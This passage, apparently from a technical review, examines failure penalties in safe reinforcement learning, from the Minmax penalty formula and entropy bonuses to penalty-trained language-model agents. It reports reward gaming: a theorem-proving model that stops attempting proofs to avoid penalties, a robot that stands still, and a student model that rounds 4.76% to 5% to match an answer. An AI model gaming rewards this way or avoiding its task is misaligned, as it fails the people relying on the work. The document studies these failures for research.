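Taken literally, this is zero whenever two different routes are equally safe, as on most maps. The formula makes sense if the minimum covers only pairs of policies that differ in safety, and the paper's own calculation leaves out policies whose differences have no effect. With rewards between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the penalty is

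$$p = \max\left\{ -R_{\min},\; (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C} \right\}.$$

The second term comes from comparing a safer policy with a riskier one. If the range of rewards includes zero, choosing the safer policy loses at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ in rewards along the way. From some state, it also lowers the chance of failure by at least $C$, which reduces the expected penalty by at least $pC$. The safer policy is therefore better if $pC > (R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$.

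### The chain-walk example

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a task of four states. An unsafe state is one step from the start, and the goal is two steps away through a middle state. The program loses 1 point per step, except that a step into the unsafe state incurs the penalty instead. One action heads for the goal and the other for the unsafe state, but each has probability $q$ of having the other's intended effect. In the middle state, the program stays put with probability $q$ on each step and otherwise reaches the goal.

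With $q = 0$ and a penalty of 1, walking into the unsafe state loses 1 point and reaching the goal loses 2, so the best policy is to fail. The same thing happened in an early version of the experiments in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), where one of the comparison planners steered toward the crash state because it carried no future cost. Adding a penalty for dead ends fixed this, although the paper describes removing such routes from the planner's search as the more robust protection.

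The penalty needed in the chain walk can be calculated exactly. Each action leads either to failure or to a journey through the middle state that loses $1 + 1/(1-q)$ points on average. The action with the lower chance of failure is better whenever the penalty for failure exceeds that average loss, however small the difference in risk. The table compares this threshold with the Minmax formula and gives the penalty that would be enough for every other choice of step rewards between $-1$ and 0.

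| Chance $q$ | Needed in this task | Needed for any such rewards | Minmax formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 2.96 | 27.5 | 100 |

The formula is exact when nothing is random, but its value becomes increasingly excessive as $q$ approaches one half. Near one half, the two actions have nearly the same risk, which makes $C$ tiny, but they also have nearly the same reward. The formula combines the smallest possible difference in risk with the largest possible difference in reward, and these may come from different pairs of policies.

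### Is any smaller penalty unsafe?

According to the 2023 theorem, any penalty above the Minmax value makes every optimal policy safe, and any penalty below it makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task's rewards. The cliff-walking grid where a fall ends the attempt contradicts the second claim, because the formula gives 37 but any penalty above 13 is enough.

The contradiction is clearer in a task whose own rewards favour safety. Let $q = 0$ and let the goal give a reward of 5. The formula then gives a penalty of 12, because the range of rewards has grown from 1 to 6. But a penalty of 1 is enough, since going to the goal scores 4, while stepping into the unsafe state with the ordinary step reward scores $-1$.

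Nangue Tasse and colleagues have since changed the claim. In a 2024 poster, they define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that leads to safe optimal policies "regardless of task rewards", and they use diameter and controllability only to bound it from above and below. They also state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple rule for learning a penalty, but its summary does not describe that penalty as the smallest possible. The first part of the theorem is the useful one for a designer, who mainly needs to know what penalty is sufficient.

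A sufficient penalty may still be undesirable. In a large task, some pair of policies may differ in risk by only one in a million, and the formula then gives a penalty of at least a million times the range of the rewards. A program trained with such a penalty would accept long detours for tiny gains in safety, like the Everest climber who spends an extra year on the mountain. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that treating every failure as maximally bad produces very risk-averse policies, and suggest smaller weights for less serious harms.

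### Learning the penalty from experience

A program can't easily measure $C$ or $D$, because each depends on what every possible policy would do. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead have the program track the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and set the penalty to the difference. The penalty can rise during training but never fall. They leave $C$ out of the rule, arguing that in a noisy task the program will sometimes fail by accident, and each accident lowers its estimates and raises the penalty.

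The first test of the rule used a small grid with a goal worth 1 point, a deduction of 0.1 per step and one square of lava. On a quarter of the moves, a random action replaced the chosen one. The test compared the rule with fixed penalties from 0 to 5, averaging the results over 70 runs of 10,000 attempts each. Small penalties produced policies that often ended in the lava, large ones slowed learning, and the learned penalty was a good compromise. When the share of random moves was raised from zero to one half, the program learned a larger penalty but also failed more often. The extra failures were unavoidable because the program started next to the lava.

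The main test used a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals among hazards. Each attempt lasted up to 1,000 steps but ended early if the robot collided. The comparison methods were a standard algorithm (TRPO), a version of it with a Lagrange multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimization, with ten runs each. All three earned high returns but still collided fairly often, even though the two constrained methods had a cost limit of zero. TRPO with the learned penalty collided far less often. It also earned less, partly because the reward favours driving straight toward the goal and the robot went around the hazards.

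The comparison shows that a well-scaled penalty can do better than constrained methods on such a task, but not that this formula is responsible. The program never used $C$, and ordinary TRPO lost only 1 point for a collision. A fairer comparison would have used TRPO with a larger fixed penalty. In another task, where the robot had to drive around a single large pillar, random interference with its actions made little difference to failures or returns over five runs.

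### Policies that never rule anything out

So far, the program has been free to avoid an action completely. Many common algorithms, including *soft actor-critic*, discourage this by paying a bonus for randomness. The measure of randomness is the *entropy* of the policy,

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) = -\sum_u \pi(u \mid x) \ln \pi(u \mid x),$$

which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if it picks among four actions with equal probability. The program maximizes the return plus $\alpha$ times the discounted sum of these entropies, where $\alpha$ is called the *temperature*. People introduced this *entropy regularization* mainly to make programs explore more, but it also changes which policy is optimal.

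The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q(x,u)/\alpha}$, where $q(x,u)$ is the value of taking the action and continuing optimally. This probability is never zero. Massiani and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no finite penalty is exact, because the policy still sometimes takes an unsafe action however low the penalty pushes its value.

Consider one decision between a safe action worth 0 and an unsafe action worth $-p$. The chance of the unsafe action is

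$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{p/\alpha}}.$$

At temperature $\alpha = 1$, a penalty of 10 reduces the chance of the unsafe action to about one in 22,000, and a penalty of 13.8 reduces it to one in a million. At $\alpha = 5$, a penalty of 10 leaves a 12% chance. The penalty has to grow in proportion to the temperature to keep the chance the same, but at a fixed temperature a modest increase makes the unsafe action much rarer. The remaining risk still adds up over many decisions.

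Massiani and colleagues prove the general version for deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. For any $\delta > 0$, every sufficiently large penalty keeps the probability of each action that leaves the viability kernel at or below $\delta$. Increasing the penalty also brings the policy arbitrarily close to the best safe policy with the same entropy bonus.

Engineers often deploy only the *mode* of a trained policy, which always takes the most likely action. With four actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 25%. If the penalty keeps the probability of every unsafe action below 25%, the mode is safe, so a finite penalty is again enough for complete safety. But the mode may not be the best safe policy for the original task, because the entropy bonus still influences which safe actions are most likely.

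### Keeping away from the cliff

The entropy bonus also moves the policy away from danger. In a square next to a cliff, only three of the four moves are safe, so a safe policy's entropy there is at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, compared with $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ where all four are safe. Squares that lead easily to the cliff's edge are also somewhat less attractive, and the effect fades with distance.

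Massiani and colleagues first demonstrated this on a small version of the cliff-walking grid, with three cliff squares in the bottom row and the target in the right-hand column. As they raised the temperature, the most likely route moved further from the cliff and became longer. When entropy was the only objective, the policy led toward the top corners, and the most likely route from the left side of the grid no longer reached the target.

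When a penalty replaced the fence around the cliff, the entropy bonus began to conflict with safety. A walker that fell stayed in the cliff but kept collecting the bonus, and it no longer lost a point per move. Apart from the penalty, falling was therefore as good as reaching the goal. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95 and a temperature of 4, the bonus alone is worth about 111 points from then on. As the temperature rose, any fixed penalty eventually became too small to discourage falling.

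### A leaning pendulum and a robot that stood still

Massiani and colleagues then trained soft actor-critic on two simulated machines, with 25 training runs at each temperature. They tested the mode of each policy over 100 attempts, adding random noise to its actions that was absent in training. Their theorems don't cover these tasks, which have continuous states and actions.

The pendulum started upright, and its reward was highest at a lean of 40°, where its motor was too weak to hold it. The penalty for falling beyond 90° was 90 points. The one-legged Hopper received its usual rewards for moving forward and staying upright, and a penalty for falling (500 points according to the text, 300 according to the list of settings). The table shows the share of attempts without a failure. At the highest noise levels, the disturbance could be as strong as the machine's strongest action.

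| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

At low temperatures, the pendulum leaned close to the edge of the viability kernel, where a small push was enough to topple it. At higher temperatures, it stayed closer to upright and received less reward. The best safe policy often operates at the limit of what is safe, a problem that a penalty alone can't solve but a higher temperature can partly remedy.

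The Hopper's results follow the same trend but vary much more between training runs. At a temperature of 1, it failed in 11% of attempts even without noise, more often than at 0.5 or 0.8. Massiani and colleagues attribute the variation to training runs that ended in suboptimal policies. They present the link between entropy and robustness as an observation, explain it informally, and leave the proof to future work.

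In both tasks, failure ended the run and, with it, the entropy bonus. According to the paper, this acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. With continuous actions, however, a sharply peaked policy has negative entropy, so ending the run avoids further losses and can act as a reward instead.

As the temperature rose, the Hopper's gait slowed, and in some training runs it learned to stand still, which Massiani and colleagues call arguably the most robust behaviour. It never fell, so it collected the reward for staying upright on every step. The policy was safe, but it didn't do the task. Removing the reward for staying upright would make standing still less attractive, but it would also remove the failure penalty implicit in that reward.

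## What happens when penalties are used in training

The theorems on failure penalties are about policies that are exactly optimal. A learning program stops after a limited number of attempts, and the policy it has reached by then may be unsafe, overcautious or useless even if the penalty is large enough in theory.

### Penalties against constraint methods

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a common set of 18 simulated control tasks for comparing safe learning methods. Each has a reward for doing the task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The layout changes at random before every attempt, so a program can't memorize one safe route. Ray and his colleagues recommend judging a method by the final policy's return and cost, and by the average cost over all of training.

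Ray and colleagues argued for constraints over fixed penalties because a designer can't work out in advance which penalty produces the required level of safety. Even if the best policy under a penalty avoids every hazard, the penalty doesn't limit the harm done before the program finds that policy. To their surprise, Constrained Policy Optimization, the method designed for constraints, performed poorly compared with standard algorithms that used a Lagrange multiplier. Both kinds of method use a penalty weight, but Constrained Policy Optimization calculates a new one from scratch at each update, while the Lagrangian methods keep one and adjust it according to how much unsafe behaviour they measure. The result therefore favoured adaptive penalties, but it gave no evidence about fixed ones, which were not among the baselines.

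Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compared a penalty of fixed weight with eight other constrained methods. If $y$ is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit, their method, IP3O, adds to the loss

$$\eta\, y \;\text{ if } y \geq 0, \qquad \eta\,\alpha\left(e^{y/\alpha} - 1\right) \;\text{ if } y < 0.$$

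This is an ordinary proportional penalty above the limit and, below it, a reward for extra safety that levels off at $\eta\alpha$. The tests involved robots running under a speed limit, robots navigating among hazards, and simulated balls and cars that had to stay within boundaries. IP3O had the fewest violations overall in the running and boundary tasks and came marginally behind the best method in the navigation tasks. With two of the running robots, the method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross earned higher rewards but struggled to stay within the limit. IP3O still needed tuning, as Hazra and colleagues set a different $\alpha$ for each group of tasks, and on running tasks a low value brought higher rewards but frequent violations.

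The IP3O paper attributes the weaker returns of earlier penalty methods to the sudden change of slope at the limit. Its comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because IP3O also rewards policies for staying below the limit, which changes which policy is best. The earlier example had a choice between a safe action and a gamble worth 1 point that fails 10% of the time, with a permitted risk of 1%. The best permitted policy gambles one time in ten, and the multiplier is 10. A proportional penalty of weight 20 on the excess risk gives exactly this policy. With IP3O's penalty, $\eta = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the best policy is never to gamble, because unused risk earns more than gambling does. This contradicts the paper's theorem that any $\eta$ at least as large as the multiplier leaves the solution unchanged. The reward for staying below the limit may also help explain IP3O's low violations,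 since it favors a safety margin that an exact penalty doesn't provide.

Wolf and colleagues checked how reliably policies met the constraint late in training, which matters because designers usually deploy the final policy. Over the last 1,000 rounds of a grid task, 92% of the policies trained with their quadratic penalty exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01, compared with 51% for a tuned primal-dual method, whose policies kept crossing back and forth over the limit. On a cart-pole task, the figures were 94% for the quadratic penalty and 53% for the primal-dual method.

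In the same experiments, increasing the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 lengthened training on the grid from about 3,500 rounds to 10,000 but barely changed the final amount of exploration. Such a slowdown would be expected, since large quadratic penalties cause ill-conditioning.

### A larger penalty without a larger margin

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars that it could not observe. The pillars stood in the same places every time, apart from random drift of up to 15 mm, so the program could learn roughly where they were. Their radius was 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in the tests. The arm could pass through a pillar and carry on, but it lost 0.2 points for each step inside. It also lost 0.05 points at every step, plus one point per metre of distance to the target.

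A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillars, and the step cost favours a short path, so the best path skims the surface. To remedy this, Hao either raised the collision penalty to 5 or 10, or kept it at 0.2 and added a penalty that starts 80 mm from a pillar and grows as the arm gets closer. The last three columns of the table show how often the arm reached the target without a collision.

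| Reward | Clearance in training layout | 30 mm pillars | 40 mm pillars | 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 plus distance penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The first and last rows average 30 training runs each, and the other rows average 10 each. A penalty of 5 made no clear difference. A penalty of 10 reduced collisions with 30 mm pillars from 6.5% to 1.0% of attempts, but only two of the ten runs still succeeded at least half the time with the largest pillars, compared with all 30 runs that used the distance penalty.

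The partial improvement at a penalty of 10 is consistent with the idea that a penalty sets how heavily the program weighs risk against reward. The pillars drift and the program varies its actions at random during training, so a path that passes close to a pillar sometimes hits it, and a larger penalty makes some clearance worthwhile. Hao does not rule out that a still larger penalty would do more.

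The comparison favoured the distance penalty, because it specifies roughly how much clearance the designer wants. But with this penalty the path was about 19% longer, and by the end of training the arm reached the target in 93.5% of attempts instead of 99.0%. The margin was fixed, so the arm kept the same distance from a pillar's centre whatever the pillar's size. Hao deliberately left out training on pillars of different sizes, which many designers would try first.

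In preliminary runs, a collision ended the attempt, and without the distance penalty the program collided every time during training. Hao calls this a failure to learn and doesn't investigate the cause. The reward may have encouraged the collisions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a program that doesn't find the target loses about 3.2 points in step penalties alone over a full attempt of 100 steps. If the collision penalty was the usual 0.2, the program would have lost fewer points by hitting a pillar early.

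### Penalties that teach inaction

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studied penalties for language models that act as agents, for example by typing commands into a computer. Its training method samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. A penalty for a forbidden action can still make the scores differ, because only some of the failed attempts include that action.

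In a test of a penalty on its own, Qwen3-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, was trained to prove theorems from the miniF2F collection of competition problems. The model lost points for every step that the proof checker Lean rejected and gained nothing for a finished proof. In all three training runs, its success rate fell to essentially zero, because the easiest way to avoid errors is not to attempt a proof.

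Training had found an optimal policy for this reward, because any policy that never incurs the penalty gets the highest possible score. A theorem prover can avoid errors by doing nothing, just as the Hopper avoided falling by standing still. The 1983 pole-balancer learned something useful from such a reward only because a pole falls unless the controller keeps acting.

A second reward combined the penalty with credit for progress on the proof. It led to perfect success in one run and collapse in the other two. With three rewards that had no penalty, the model did not collapse in any run.

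Li and Shi found that badly chosen rules had a similar effect when they trained a model with 4 billion parameters on customer service for a simulated airline. General rules, such as confirming before taking certain actions, had little to do with whether the customer got the right result, and within a few rounds the model stopped taking those actions. Rules based on the airline's policies did not cause this collapse, but on average they did no better than rewarding the result alone.

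Li and Shi give four rules for using penalties safely:

- Penalize specific actions that a program can check, such as deleting files, and never a mere lack of progress.
- Keep the reward for completing the task as the main reason to act.
- Give credit for the permitted alternative, such as reading a file before overwriting it.
- Make sure the model sometimes tries that alternative, with demonstrations if necessary, and can't trick the check.

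One study tested a penalty for harmful commands on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a real command shell, using a 4-billion-parameter model and five training runs. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The model did not become passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per attempt, up from 4 without the penalty. It succeeded on 10% of attempts with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. Because success was so rare, the test can't show whether the penalty would lower a more capable model's success rate. On simpler tasks that the models could solve, the full method brought violations close to zero and kept success high.

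The check also has to be accurate. In one comparison, the model itself, rather than a fixed program, checked whether it had broken a rule. It caught every violation but raised false alarms at a rate of about 6%. Training with these checks left 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 with the fixed program. Massiani and colleagues' condition for penalizing failure early likewise requires that a safe policy is never penalized.

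### Worst-case limits on a language model's reasoning

*The Weakest Link* uses a failure penalty to train a small student language model with the help of a larger teacher model. The student earns 1 point for a correct final answer to a math problem. This reward alone can encourage bad reasoning. In one example, a student calculated 4.76% and then rounded it to 5% to match the expected answer.

The method therefore also requires the student's reasoning to be plausible to the teacher. Let $c_t$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the teacher assigns to the student's $t$-th token, which is a word or part of one. At every length $T$, the average so far must stay within a limit $d$:

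$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \leq d.$$

With $d = \ln 2$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities so far must be at least one half. Later tokens can't undo a violation, so breaking the limit is like entering a failure set, and the student receives a penalty $n$.

An ordinary penalty on the average over the whole text lets a student make up for one implausible step with a lot of predictable text. With 100 tokens and $d = \ln 2$, the total allowance is 69, and a single token could use all of it. The stricter limit allows the first token only 0.69, but the hundredth could still use the full 69 if the earlier tokens used none of it. The method therefore stops later text from making up for an earlier error, but earlier text can still make up for a later one.

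The safety guarantee holds only as $n$ approaches infinity, and only if some policy can satisfy the constraint, which none can if $d$ is too strict. The paper suggests first training a model by imitation, then choosing $d$ so that most of the model's correct answers satisfy the constraint. If the model never solves a problem, there are no correct answers to guide the choice of $d$ for that problem.

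The experiments used a fixed penalty of 20. Each table cell gives the share of correct final answers, followed by the share of texts that stayed within $\ln 2$ throughout. MATH and GSM-Symbolic are sets of mathematics problems.

| Student and test | Reward alone | Penalty, $d = \ln 2$ | Penalty, $d = \ln 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 34.8% / 28.6% | 33.8% / 86.6% | 34.9% / 81.3% |
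| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 18.8% / 14.3% | 18.1% / 62.6% | 20.5% / 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM-Symbolic | 76.2% / 1.0% | 73.0% / 60.4% | 76.1% / 83.9% |

The penalty made the texts much more plausible to the teacher with little or no loss of correct answers, but it improved reasoning less. Another language model graded 30.0% of the first student's solutions as correct throughout with $d = \ln 4$, compared with 27.5% for the reward alone and 29.5% for the best of five weights on an ordinary averaged penalty. The designer still had to tune the limit, since correct answers on the first test dropped to 28.8% with an even stricter one, $d = \ln(4/3)$.

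During training, nearly all texts stayed within the limit. In the tests, the students with $d = \ln 2$ stayed within it in only 60% to 87% of texts. *The Weakest Link* attributes the drop to differences between the training and test problems. A theorem about optimal behaviour on every possible text doesn't guarantee that a student trained on some problems will behave the same way on others.

### Why learning goes wrong

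A large penalty can stop a program from exploring before it has learned the task. Pham and colleagues gave their simulated robot 10 points for reaching a target and took away 10 for hitting an obstacle. Ignoring the small penalty for time, trying scores better on average than standing still if the robot succeeds more than half the time. If the penalty for hitting an obstacle were 100, the robot would have to succeed more than 91% of the time. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time early in training would then score better by standing still, even though with practice it might never fail.

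Thomas and colleagues found that their simulated robots made slower progress with larger penalties. Pham and colleagues did not measure this effect, because their experiments compare learned constraints with no constraints rather than comparing different penalties.

Li and Shi measured a more basic limit on exploration. In one of their tasks, writing to a protected file had no effect unless the model had first read an access file and requested permission. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions stated the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with zero success, because a reward can't reinforce something the model never does. A single scripted demonstration raised success on new versions of the task to 100%.

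A large penalty can also weaken the effect of the task reward. Many programs that compare attempts within a group divide the scores by their standard deviation. Suppose that, of eight attempts, four succeed and score 1, three fail harmlessly and score 0, and one breaks a rule and scores $-1$. After this scaling, a success scores 1.44 more than a harmless failure. If breaking the rule scores $-20$ instead, the difference shrinks to 0.15, and the harmless failures score above average. Li and Shi avoid this by scaling the penalties and the task rewards separately.

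Rare failures cause a sampling problem that a larger penalty doesn't solve. If a policy fails once in 1,000 attempts and the program updates it after every 64, about 94% of the updates include no failure. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected loss is 1 point per attempt, but the program's estimate is usually 0 and occasionally 15.6. Doubling the penalty doubles both the expected loss and the errors in the estimate, so the danger is no easier to detect. The extra noise also makes the task reward harder to learn from.

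*The Weakest Link* reduces this noise by calculating the immediate penalty for every possible next token instead of waiting for the student to choose a bad one. The paper proves that this lowers the variance of that part of the update. The calculation is practical because a single pass through the teacher gives the probabilities of all the tokens. A robot without a model of its surroundings can't check every action this way.

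Another problem may arise at the edge of the viability kernel, where the true value function can drop suddenly and a neural network tends to smooth out the drop. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the network replaces the drop with a straight slope from 1 m inside the kernel to 1 m outside it. Half a metre inside, the estimate is about 80 points too low with a penalty of 2,000, but about 19,000 too low with a penalty of 100,000. Braking to a stop from there loses only about 1,400 points, so the larger error could make the car far too cautious. Half a metre outside, the estimate is too high by the same amount and may understate the danger. This calculation illustrates a conjecture, since the experiments above did not measure such errors separately.

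Finally, a program that learns only from a failure penalty has to fail in order to learn. In the drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, most training steps violated a constraint even with the best penalty. Hao tested the robot arm regularly during training and recorded how many steps it took to stop colliding. With the collision penalty alone, the median was 127,500 steps, and in nine of the 30 runs the arm was still colliding when training ended at 150,000. With the distance penalty, the median was at most 15,000, because the arm could learn from coming too close to a pillar without hitting it.
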